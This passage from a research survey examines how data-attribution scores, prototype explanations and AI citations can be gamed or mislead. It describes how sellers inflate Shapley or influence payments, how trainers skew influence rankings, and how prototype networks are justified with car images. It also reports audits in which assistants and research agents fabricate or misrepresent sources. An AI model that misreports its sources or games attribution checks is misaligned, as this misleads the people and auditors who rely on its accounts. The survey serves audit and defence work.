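| Small colour photographs | TRAK | 0.95% | 1.76% | 1.9 |
| Shakespeare's plays | TRAK | 0.35% | 0.92% | 2.6 |

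In both MNIST tests, the provider supplied only 100 of the 11,000 training images. It needed only to query the previous version of the model, without access to the model's weights or other providers' data. A second method, which required knowledge of the kind of data and the training procedure, multiplied the provider's share by 2.1 to 4.6. Both methods assume that most of the training data stays the same between versions of the model. Random changes of the same size had far less effect.

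The changes work partly because unusual examples tend to have high influence. In the earlier example with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, removing the 10 moved the average most. An altered image may therefore really influence the model more, in which case its score is accurate but the extra payment is undeserved. The Data Shapley result supports this possibility, because that method measures an example's value by training on many subsets of the data, and the provider's share still almost doubled. If so, retraining the model without the altered images might confirm their high scores instead of exposing the manipulation.

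Memorisation scores, which measure how strongly a model memorised an example, can also be gamed. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (2025) finds that a seller can raise them without knowing the distribution of the data.

A seller can also gain by opening several accounts. Suppose a model is worth 1 if it trains on data from both A and B, and nothing if either is missing. Each contributor is paid its *Shapley value*, the average value it adds when contributors join in a random order. Whoever joins last adds the whole value, so A and B each receive 1/2. If A splits its data between two accounts, and the model needs both parts, three contributors are equally likely to join last. Each receives 1/3, so A gets 2/3 in total. With *k* accounts, A would receive *k*/(*k* + 1), or 90% with nine accounts, although the data has not changed.

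*Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) uses this example to prove that no payment rule can both give every account its exact Shapley value and always prevent a seller from gaining by splitting. The paper's alternative groups copies and near-copies of the same data and values each group as one contribution. In tests with copied data, sellers who cheated received 1.74 times their honest payment under the ordinary Shapley rule and 0.96 times with grouping.

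This defence depends on finding the copies. If a seller splits its data between accounts without overlap, there are no copies to find, and the buyer needs other evidence that the accounts belong to the same person. Grouping probably wouldn't stop the provider in Wang and colleagues' experiment either, because it submitted only one altered version of each image. Grouping too broadly can also merge similar work from two honest sellers and underpay both.

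Contribution scores can also be gamed when a model is trained without pooling the data in one place. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) observes that existing defences for such systems mostly look for data or updates that would damage the model, but a participant can inflate its score without damaging anything.

### Developers who want a system to look accountable

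Whoever trains the model can distort influence scores without changing any data. In *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024) trained alternative models that were almost as accurate as the honestly trained model but ranked the training examples differently. On three image datasets, they tried to move randomly chosen examples to the top of the influence ranking. They succeeded for 64% to 88% of the examples while losing at most 3 percentage points of accuracy.

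A trainer who colluded with a data seller could use this to increase the seller's payment. Making up the scores would be riskier, because an auditor can supply new examples to test whether the scores have the mathematical structure of real influence scores. In the experiment, the scores were correct for the dishonest model.

The same weakness affects a method for making models fairer, which uses one model's influence scores to decide how much weight each training example should have in the next. Yadav and colleagues altered the first model without changing its predicted classes. In the next model, the gap between groups in how often it predicted a favourable outcome widened by up to 16%, with similar accuracy. All of these experiments used simple linear models, so they don't show how easily someone could do the same to a large language model. Yadav and colleagues also prove that, even for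 linear models, some examples can never reach the top of the influence ranking.

A prototype network's decisions depend on the cases it displays, so they seem harder to misrepresent. But Baniecki and Biecek (2025) found in *Birds look like cars* that those cases can be almost irrelevant to the task. They took ProtoViT, which classifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with prototypes, replaced each prototype with the closest match they could find in photographs of cars, and then adjusted the final layer. They ran the same experiment with photographs of bird species that the network had not been trained to recognise.

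| Version of the network | Accuracy, original prototypes | Accuracy, other bird species | Accuracy, cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |

The best network kept over 85% accuracy while justifying its decisions with parts of cars. In one correct prediction of a least auklet, a seabird, the strongest evidence was the similarity between the bird's eye and a car's headlight, which scored 3.23 out of 4. Other prototypes matched black wings with black car doors. A viewer shown only small patches may see two dark, curved shapes and accept the match.

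These explanations were faithful in the narrow sense that the headlight's score counted towards the result. But the encoder had already learned to separate bird species, and some patches of cars happened to be close enough to the original prototypes to preserve most of that ability. Here the developer changed the cases used to explain the network's decisions, whereas the earlier experiments with noise and compression changed the photographs it classified or learned from.

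The unfamiliar birds are a more realistic warning than the cars, which a dishonest developer would have little reason to display. The birds would look plausible to most people, and using them lowered the two larger networks' accuracy by less than 2 percentage points. Baniecki and Biecek also showed that a developer can make a network's explanations hide a deliberately planted fault.

### What would expose the manipulation

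The useful check depends on what the system cites and on what the manipulator controls:

| What the system cites | What the manipulator must control | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Stored cases | The trained network and its prototypes | Tracing each prototype back to a full training photograph |
| Retrieved documents | A page that the system's search will find | Comparing the page with independent sources |
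| Training examples, when a seller cheats | The data it submits or the accounts it uses | Looking for near-copies and verifying who owns each account |
| Training examples, when the trainer cheats | The training process | Verifying or repeating the training |

Sources that the model invents from memory don't fit this table, because they can appear without anyone controlling anything. They are also the easiest to expose, since a reader can look them up. Naboulsi recommends building this check into training and evaluation. However, paywalls and gaps in legal databases can make a real source look doubtful, and a lookup doesn't catch a real source that fails to support the claim. Naboulsi had planned to count cases of unsupported claims, but the automated judge never reported one, so the study provides no evidence of how common they are.

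Changing the prompt may also help. With an added instruction that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation, 31.9% of all answers contained a citation, compared with 67.7% when the prompt was only the question. This probably removes some good citations as well as fake ones. A detector that uses the model's activations could be more selective. On one small model, it scored 0.886 at telling fake citations from real ones, where 0.5 is chance. But it had to be trained on labelled citations, and a detector trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance.

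Tests of faithfulness offer little protection against publishers who game citations. If a search tool describes an invented concept and cites the page where it was made up, the page exists, supports the answer and very probably caused it, so a deletion test would confirm that the citation was faithful. An overseer needs to know who wrote the page and whether anyone independent agrees with it. Search companies can try to remove such pages before their tools cite them. Google's spam policies now cover attempts to manipulate its AI answers, according to *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026), which also describes a Cornell Tech paper on why such rules are difficult to enforce at the source.

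Yadav and colleagues suggest two ways to defend influence scores against a dishonest trainer, but tested neither. The trainer could supply a cryptographic proof that it followed the agreed training procedure, though this would not help if a seller had altered the data beforehand. Or an auditor could check whether the model is at a minimum of its training loss, but an honestly trained large language model could fail that check because developers usually stop training before that point.

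An auditor with the training set could catch the car prototypes by running each displayed photograph through the network and checking that it shows the right species and produces the stored vector. This check would not establish that the network's measure of similarity matches a person's, or reveal whether a developer had shown only the cases that favour a decision, as someone can when citing past rulings.

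Baniecki and Biecek suggest considering *concept bottleneck models* where security matters. These models first predict features that people have named and labelled, such as wing colour, and then use those features to identify the species. A developer can't swap in pictures of cars, because the model has no prototypes to replace. But someone has to choose and label the features, and Baniecki and Biecek did not try to attack such a model.

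## Audits of citing systems in public use

Outsiders can audit a commercial product by asking it questions and comparing its answers with the sources it cites, though they usually can't inspect its weights or training data. Researchers, lawyers and journalists have audited many products this way. The error rates they report vary widely, partly because they don't all count the same things as errors.

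### Search engines in 2023

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) is an early audit that put 1,450 questions to each of four AI search engines. The questions ranged from old Google searches to essay topics from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford. Thirty-four people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk graded the answers after passing a qualification test.

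Human graders opened the cited pages and judged how many of the sentences about the outside world were fully supported by their citations (recall) and how many of the citations supported their sentence (precision). They also rated how helpful each answer seemed on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Search engine | Citation recall | Citation precision | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
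| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% | 4.50 |

YouChat rarely cited anything, which lowers the average recall a great deal. The other three engines averaged 65%.

Of the four engines Liu and colleagues compared, the one with the least precise citations seemed the most helpful, and the one with the most precise citations seemed the least helpful. They report a correlation of −0.96 between citation precision and perceived helpfulness, but four engines are weak evidence of a general pattern. They attribute the result to copying, which makes a citation accurate even if the cited page doesn't answer the question. When they asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied mostly irrelevant statements about biological evolution, which its citations supported.

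### Legal research tools

Legal research companies have made strong promises about their citations. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". A Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero" in one of the company's Westlaw products.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three AI legal research tools on more than 200 legal questions registered in advance and reviewed the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained incorrect information or falsely claimed that a source supported a statement. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, less often than GPT-4 did without a legal database.

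Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research had the highest hallucination rate of the three tools, nearly twice that of the others, and answered 42% of the questions accurately. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI was the most accurate, at 65%. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, had a fairly low hallucination rate, partly because it gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions. At least two-fifths of its complete answers were therefore hallucinations.

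The definition covers invented cases and real cases that don't support the claim. A search of a legal database would expose an invented case, but a lawyer has to read a real one to see whether it supports the claim. A promise of "linked" citations could be literally true even when the case doesn't support the claim, because the link leads to a real case.

To catch an error, a lawyer sometimes has to read the cited case and also check what later courts did with it. In a question the researchers tried before the main test, Lexis+ AI answered with the "undue burden" standard for abortion laws from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*. That case did set the standard, but the US Supreme Court overruled it in 2022.

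### Invented precedents in court

Some lawyers have filed AI-generated citations without checking them. In an early example, the 2023 New York case *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawyer used ChatGPT and cited ten fabricated authorities. Damien Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, collects such cases from around the world. It generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material.

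The database held about 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By October 10, 2026, it listed 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill, an AI vendor that checked the page two days later. These counts don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without a problem or contained errors that no court noticed. Some of the growth may come from judges and opposing lawyers checking more carefully.

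Charlotin records whether each filing contained fabricated material, false quotations or misrepresented sources. Of the 50 newest entries in early May 2026, 42 involved something fabricated and 15 involved a misrepresented source, but only one involved misrepresentation alone. Courts may notice invented cases more often because they are easier to check. The audit of legal tools gives no reason to think misrepresented cases are rare.

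The database also lists specialised legal tools. In late April 2026, two US courts each fined a lawyer $2,500 over fabricated cases in filings, seven in one matter and three in the other, and the entries list LexisNexis products. Another entry lists CoCounsel, whose maker had said that the tool "does not make up facts". However, an entry doesn't establish how the error arose, and a lawyer may have used more than one tool.

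Judges and arbitrators have also relied on invented precedents in the official reasons for their decisions. In April 2026, a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because the award relied on authorities that did not exist. In May, Georgia's Supreme Court vacated a trial court's order in a case where the database lists both a prosecutor and a judge as AI users. Two of the cited cases were fabricated and two were misrepresented.

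Some courts now require lawyers to check that a case exists and how they use it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a change to Florida court rules that requires filers to verify that legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited".

### Deep research agents

A research agent may cite dozens of pages in one report, too many for most people to check by hand. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, automated the work. They ran 14 language models in a research agent with web search, using questions from a set of 130, and asked three things about each citation:

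- *Does the link work?* Software tries to open the page.
- *Is the page relevant?* A language model judges whether the page and the claim concern the same topic, using the first 5,000 characters of the page.
- *Does the page support the claim?* A language model compares the facts, numbers and dates. The citation fails if the page contradicts the claim or doesn't mention it, or if the model is unsure.

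The researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions by hand to calibrate the last check. These are the results for six of the models:

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
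| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

GPT-5.4's links nearly always led to a working page on the right topic, but fewer than half of its citations passed the support check. The three open-weight models in the study often failed to produce a cited report. The best of them produced one for 40% of the questions.

When Onweller and colleagues let models search more by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's support rate fell from 78.6% to 16.7% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 80.0% to 57.9%. The links still worked and the cited pages were still relevant. The researchers suggest that the models struggle to keep facts from many sources apart. Agents that search more may also make more detailed claims, which are harder to support. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

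The support rates may be too low. When a cited sentence follows several uncited ones, the software applies the citation to all of them, although the model may have meant it only for the cited sentence. Each model may also have been tested on 30 questions rather than 130, because the share of questions for which it produced a cited report is always a multiple of one-thirtieth. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested.

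Other audits give different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) mentions one in which the cited page supported the claim for 78% of citations from OpenAI Deep Research and 94% from Claude with search. In another, which used 100 tasks drawn from real use of Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The audits used different questions, products and scoring rules, so the gap between 94% and 65% doesn't show that one product is better.

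*Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) found that 10% to 20% of claims in financial reports could not be verified from their citations. Two errors from such reports show why it helps to score separately whether a link works and whether the page supports the claim. One report stated that the UK's competition regulator closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024. Its citation would pass a link check because the government page was real, but the page gave the closing date as November 3. Another report correctly described Synopsys's $35 billion acquisition of Ansys, but its citation would fail a link check because, according to a web archive, the cited page had never existed.

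### News assistants

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports a large audit of AI assistants' answers about the news, organised by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put 30 common questions to the free versions of four assistants. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, and whether the assistant separated opinion from fact or added opinions of its own.

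A sourcing problem could be a source that didn't support the claim, a missing source, or a false or unverifiable statement about where information came from. The table shows the share of answers with problems that the journalists considered significant:

| Assistant | Significant sourcing problem | Significant problem of any kind |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% | 76% |
| ChatGPT | 24% | 36% |
| Copilot | 15% | 37% |
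| Perplexity | 15% | 30% |
| All four | 31% | 45% |

Gemini accounts for more than half of the sourcing problems, while the other three assistants have them in an average of 18% of their answers. Answers seem to have improved since an earlier BBC study. For the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%.

Some answers cited sources that had little to do with them. Asked about the name "Gulf of America", Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT but referred to only three. The others included a 2012 article about a mumps outbreak. Journalists at the Finnish broadcaster Yle used the term "ceremonial citations" for references that look thorough but don't support the text.

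An assistant can also misuse a source by treating its lack of coverage as evidence that something did not happen. A Georgian broadcaster asked Perplexity whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. Perplexity found nothing about this on the broadcaster's website and answered that, according to the website, he had not.

The graders had a stake in the result because their employers want more control over how AI companies use their journalism. They also began each question by asking the assistant to use their employer's material where possible. Most people don't ask for news this way, and the request may have led assistants to cite a broadcaster that had little on the subject. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still gives the 2025 figures, which describe products that have since changed.

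The 31% is also a rate per answer, so it can't be compared directly with a rate per citation. If 5% of an assistant's citations are wrong and the errors are independent, an answer with ten citations has about a 40% chance of containing at least one wrong citation. An assistant that cites more could therefore have a higher error rate per answer even if its citations are just as accurate.

### What an audit cannot see

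These audits can show whether a source exists and supports a statement, but not whether the model used it. Testing that would take an experiment, such as editing the source and asking again, which an outsider usually can't do with a live product. Even an incorrect citation doesn't show whether the model used the source, because the agent that gave the wrong date for the Amazon investigation may have ignored the page or misread it.

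An agent's working notes can help auditors locate errors. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), annotators compared sentences in research reports with the plan, research notes and list of verified sources that other parts of the system had passed to its writing component. If the notes were right and the report was wrong, the error probably arose in the writing. The annotation guidelines call a sentence "faithful" if it agrees with this material, but agreement shows only that the material supports the sentence.

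Most audits also don't check whether the cited source is reliable. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, found no benchmark that checks the whole chain from the claim to the citation, the passage and the source's reliability. An answer that cited a concept its publisher had made up could therefore get full marks for its citations.

### OLMoTrace: finding matching training text

Checking cited pages also does not show what a model learned in training. Most companies keep their training data private, but the research institute Ai2 publishes the data for its OLMo models. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that searches this data, which contains trillions of tokens, for text that matches a model's answer word for word. The search takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer of 450 tokens.

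*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) sets out the main steps, using a similar program:

1. *Find the matches.* Starting from each token in the answer, the program looks for the longest run of text that appears exactly in the training data.
2. *Keep the rare ones.* It multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each run and keeps the runs with the lowest scores. This removes stock phrases that match many documents by chance. For an answer of 450 tokens, it keeps 23 runs.
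3. *Show the documents.* It retrieves up to ten documents that contain each run, with some of the surrounding text.

OLMoTrace also merges overlapping runs, which can make a match look longer than it is. If one document contains "the bridge opened in 1932" and another contains "opened in 1932 after eight years of work", the tool could highlight "the bridge opened in 1932 after eight years of work" even if no document contains that whole phrase.

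An exact match establishes that the words were in the training data, which is more certain than an influence estimate, but not that the matching document caused the output. The model may have learned the fact from other documents that worded it differently, or built the phrase from common patterns. The statement may also be false, since training data contains false statements.

The absence of a match doesn't rule out influence. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name broke the match into short fragments that many programs share, so the true source of longer pieces of code often no longer ranked first. Word-for-word search would also miss most of the sentences that taught Dai and colleagues' models grammar indirectly.

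OLMoTrace is especially limited when the output is a judgment. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used it to study an OLMo model's answers to moral questions. Of the tokens that matched training text, 86% were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation, and only about 1% in the decision. A decision may be only a word or two long, which leaves almost nothing to match, so the low share doesn't show that training text influenced the decision less.

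## Experiments on whether people catch more errors

Audits count a tool's errors, but the harm an error does depends partly on whether the user notices it. To study whether people notice errors, researchers give them a mix of right and wrong AI outputs and vary what appears beside the outputs, such as similar past cases, links to sources or a written explanation.

### What counts as catching an error

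Suppose an AI system gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right. A reviewer who accepts all of them makes 80 correct decisions without catching a single error. Another reviewer rejects 15 of the 20 wrong answers but also rejects 15 right ones, and so also makes 80 correct decisions. Both reviewers are 80% accurate overall, so an experiment has to report separately how often people reject wrong answers and how often they reject right ones.

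*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) measures overreliance as the percentage of an AI's wrong predictions that a person accepts. Overreliance is 100% for the reviewer who accepts everything and 25% for the other reviewer.

A person might have made the same mistake without the AI, however. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, therefore ask for the person's own answer, then show the AI's answer, and then let the person revise. This gives two measures:

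- *Relative self-reliance* covers cases where the person started out right and the AI was wrong. It is the share of these cases in which the person kept the right answer.
- *Relative AI reliance* covers cases where the person started out wrong and the AI was right. It is the share of these cases in which the person switched to the right answer.

Trust and satisfaction are poor substitutes for these measures. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), describes an experiment in which people used an AI search tool to choose between cars. Participants reported a more satisfying experience even when their decisions were less accurate.

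### Similar cases beside a decision

In *Play MNIST For Me!*, Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020) tested a twin system, in which a separate lookup finds similar training examples after a network has decided. They showed 165 people the network's classifications of handwritten digits. One group also saw the three most similar training images, while the other saw three unrelated digits. Everyone rated how correct each classification was, from 1 to 5.

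People rated the network's mistakes as slightly more correct with the similar cases (1.82) than without them (1.62). The cases had no detectable effect on ratings of correct classifications, which averaged about 4.7. The pattern was the same in a second experiment with 184 people, who rated mistakes 1.40 with the cases and 1.24 without them.

All four averages are well below the midpoint of 3, so people still recognised the mistakes. Ford and colleagues suggest that the cases show a network working consistently from mislabelled data. For example, a 6 the network read as a 0 looks less absurd beside zeros that resemble sixes. Some participants may therefore have given a higher rating because the mistake was understandable, without believing the answer was right.

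The number of mistakes people saw mattered more than the similar cases did. People gave the mistakes an average rating of 1.23 when 3% of the classifications were wrong and 1.93 when 30% were wrong. They also trusted the system less when it made more mistakes, but the similar cases had no detectable effect on trust.

Most adults can read digits without help, but few can tell 200 bird species apart. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) used this harder task to test two prototype networks, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. ProtoTree arranges its patch comparisons in a decision tree. For comparison, they also tested two methods that highlight important image regions with a heatmap. They recruited 950 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, 50 for each of 19 studies, and hid the species names so that nobody could rely on knowledge of birds.

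In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right:

| Explanation | Right predictions that people believed | Wrong predictions that people believed |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% |
| BagNet (heatmap) | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| GradCAM (heatmap) | 72.4% | 67.2% |

A convincing explanation was therefore weak evidence that the prediction was right. Suppose a network is right 80% of the time. If someone finds its ProtoPNet explanation convincing, the chance that the prediction is right rises only to about 85%. With ProtoTree, it rises to about 81%.

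People in the study, who all saw explanations, believed more than half of the wrong predictions. The researchers conclude that explanations make people trust predictions, including wrong ones, but the study doesn't show that the explanations caused this trust because it had no group without them. The species names were hidden, so such a group would have had nothing to judge.

In another task, participants saw four predictions with their explanations and tried to pick the right one, where guessing would succeed 25% of the time. They succeeded 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, compared with 71.2% with GradCAM's heatmaps. Their ratings of how similar two image patches looked had almost no correlation (0.06) with ProtoTree's scores. This fits Hoffmann and colleagues' finding that such networks can match patches for reasons people don't see.

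Participants liked having explanations anyway. On average, they would choose a model without explanations only if it was 6.2 percentage points more accurate than one with them for a low-risk use, and 10.9 points more accurate for a high-risk use.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili, 2023) criticises the design of these studies. Participants did not see how strongly each prototype had matched, and the rectangles around the matched regions could include parts of the image that the network had not used. Seeing the full calculation might have helped participants, but they would have needed longer to read it. ProtoTree's complete tree, for example, has 511 decision nodes.

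### Whether examples help people resist bad advice

Casolin and colleagues compared examples against heatmaps and included a group that saw no explanations. Their 274 participants, most of them psychology students or online workers, identified birds in 12 photographs using a reference image for each species. After giving a first answer, they saw the AI's suggestion, which was right in seven of the 12 cases, and could change their minds. The example group also saw the two training images that the network treated as most similar.

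| What accompanied the AI's suggestion | Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | Switched to a right answer when the AI was right | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88.8% | 41.1% | 66.9% |
| Heatmap | 83.7% | 33.1% | 65.5% |
| Two similar images | 79.3% | 49.0% | 65.4% |
| Similar images with heatmaps | 72.7% | 50.4% | 63.4% |

People who saw examples followed the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. When the two groups that saw examples were combined, they kept a right answer against bad advice less often than people who saw no explanation, by between 1.0 and 24.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval). Final accuracy differed only slightly, because the examples also helped people accept good advice.

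The examples did show people which species the AI was suggesting. In a second task, participants had to guess the AI's suggestion from the explanation alone. When the suggestion was wrong, people with good examples guessed it 33.6 percentage points more often than people with good heatmaps. Knowing which species the AI was suggesting evidently didn't help them see that it was wrong.

Casolin and colleagues describe an image-classification experiment by Humer and colleagues in which examples helped people identify wrong advice. Other studies have found that examples mislead people, so the effect probably depends on which examples they see.

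### Why typical examples can expose a mistake

When a network is wrong, the nearest neighbours can be unusual members of the wrong class that happen to look like the input, which makes the mistake seem reasonable. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, tried showing typical members of the predicted class instead. Their method works as follows:

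1. Find the regions of an image that most affect the network's predictions for each class, and keep those that matter across many images.
2. Build a typical image *P* for the class by taking the median of each pixel across its training images.
3. Compare each training image *N* in the predicted class with *P*, using the score Σ‖*M*ᵢ ⊙ (*N* − *P*)‖². Each mask *M*ᵢ keeps one of the important regions and sets the rest of the image to zero.
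4. Show the three images with the lowest scores.

The researchers tested this on 98 native English speakers, using digits from Kannada, an Indian script. Participants saw 36 classifications, half of them wrong, and rated how correct each one was. One group saw typical examples and the other saw ordinary nearest neighbours.

People shown typical examples rated the mistakes lower than the other group did, at 2.49 out of 5 compared with 2.83, and rated correct classifications almost the same, at 4.33 compared with 4.35. They were also faster, taking 12.9 seconds per item instead of 15.7. The groups did not differ significantly in trust or in how helpful they found the examples, so a survey of opinions would not have shown the improvement.

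The 6 that a network reads as a 0 illustrates the difference from the earlier digit study. Zeros that resemble sixes make the classification look plausible, while typical zeros make the mismatch obvious, even to someone who has never seen the script before.

The improvement is modest, and an average of 2.49 suggests that people were often unsure. Typical examples helped people more than nearest neighbours did, but the experiment had no group without examples, so we can't tell whether typical examples help more than showing none.

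Typical examples also provide less information about how the network reached its decision. The scoring formula doesn't include the new image, so the image affects which examples are selected only through its predicted class. The selected examples were an average distance of 6.87 from the new image, compared with 4.92 for ordinary neighbours. They show what the predicted class usually looks like, which is useful for spotting a mistake but doesn't identify the cases that influenced the network.

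### Links that people trust but rarely open

A citation can affect readers even if they never open it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions and rate their trust in its answers from 1 to 10. ChatGPT-4 wrote the answers, which appeared with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw citations to pages that a search engine had found for the answer, while others saw citations to random pages found for other people's questions.

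Average trust was 7.73 for answers without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. People trusted answers with random citations about 0.27 points less than answers with relevant ones. Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised trust, but their estimates imply an increase of only about 0.13 points over no citations, and they did not test that difference directly.

Participants checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers, or about 10%. Holding the mouse over a citation to see its web address counted as checking. People gave lower trust ratings to answers they had checked, but this doesn't show that checking lowered their trust, because they may have been more likely to check answers they already doubted. The experiment didn't measure whether the answers were right, so it can't show whether the extra trust led people to accept more errors.

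### Sources help, but explanations can cancel the benefit

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured the effect of sources on wrong answers. In a preregistered experiment, 308 people each answered eight difficult factual questions with two possible answers. One question was whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Participants saw an answer from an AI system called Theta, which was wrong half the time. They could open any sources it listed, but the researchers asked them not to search the web.

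| What accompanied the AI's answer | People's accuracy when the AI was right | People's accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

With sources alone, people caught 10 percentage points more of the errors. Adding an explanation removed most of this gain. Even in the best condition, people accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers. The researchers chose questions on which people in a pilot study did worse than guessing, so the wrong answers probably seemed more plausible than they would in everyday use.

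The best display depends on how often the AI is right. If the rates in the table held, an explanation with sources would lead to more right answers overall than sources alone once the AI was right more than about 57% of the time, though people shown the explanation would still miss more of the AI's errors. A company that wants customers to get right answers and an overseer who wants to find failures could reasonably choose different displays.

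Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When the AI was wrong and sources were available, people who opened one were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. Participants chose whether to open the sources, so part of this gap may be because those who did were more careful. When the AI was wrong, sources made people more confident in their final answers, even though most of those answers were wrong too.

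Explanations did less harm when they were inconsistent. For example, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, or about half. When Theta's answer was wrong, people were right 30.3% of the time if the explanation was inconsistent and 16.7% if it was consistent. Only three of the 12 questions had inconsistent explanations, so other differences between the questions may explain the gap.

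### Reading the evidence or reading an argument

People who open a source still have to find the relevant part. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three ways to help them. Their 162 participants checked 15 answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. The answers gave details such as where a study took place or what it found, and on average 30% of them were wrong. One group could read the full article, another saw the three passages that a keyword search ranked highest, and the third saw an explanation written by a language model.

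| What people saw | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers accepted | Overall accuracy | Seconds per correct judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | About 74% | About 91% | 85.7% | 45.8 |
| Three passages | About 81% | About 84% | 83.1% | 33.0 |
| AI explanation | About 40% | About 98% | 80.8% | 25.4 |

The rates for wrong and right answers are approximate and were calculated from the reported accuracy and acceptance rates, given that 30% of the answers were wrong. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups in statistical tests, but people with the explanation were significantly worse at rejecting wrong answers than either other group.

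Out of 100 answers, people with the full article would miss about 8 errors and reject about 6 right answers, while people with the AI explanation would miss about 18 errors and reject about 1 right answer. The explanation saved time and people rated their workload lower with it, but it would be a poor choice for tasks where missing an error is much worse than checking an answer again.

The explanation group received particularly misleading advice. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had instructed the language model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. It sometimes gave reasons against a wrong answer anyway. Explanations that gave the case for and against each answer might have done less harm.

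The researchers excluded articles for which participants had opened too little of the supporting information, so the missed errors can't be due only to people ignoring it. Participants who read the explanation carefully could still miss an error, because they couldn't compare it with the article.

### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain overreliance as a choice that people make, often without thinking about it, by weighing effort against benefit. A person can do the task alone, check the AI's answer or simply accept it. Accepting takes almost no effort, so people will check only if the benefit justifies the extra effort. An explanation helps if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone.

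For example, suppose checking a source takes two minutes and an undetected error takes 30 minutes to repair. If one answer in ten is wrong and the check always finds the error, checking saves an average of three minutes of repair per answer, so it is worth doing. If only one answer in 100 is wrong, it saves an average of 18 seconds and isn't worth doing. On this account, people may reasonably check less as a system becomes more accurate, which makes them more likely to miss the errors that remain.

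The researchers tested the idea in five experiments with 731 participants in total. People had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who traced the route could find the error.

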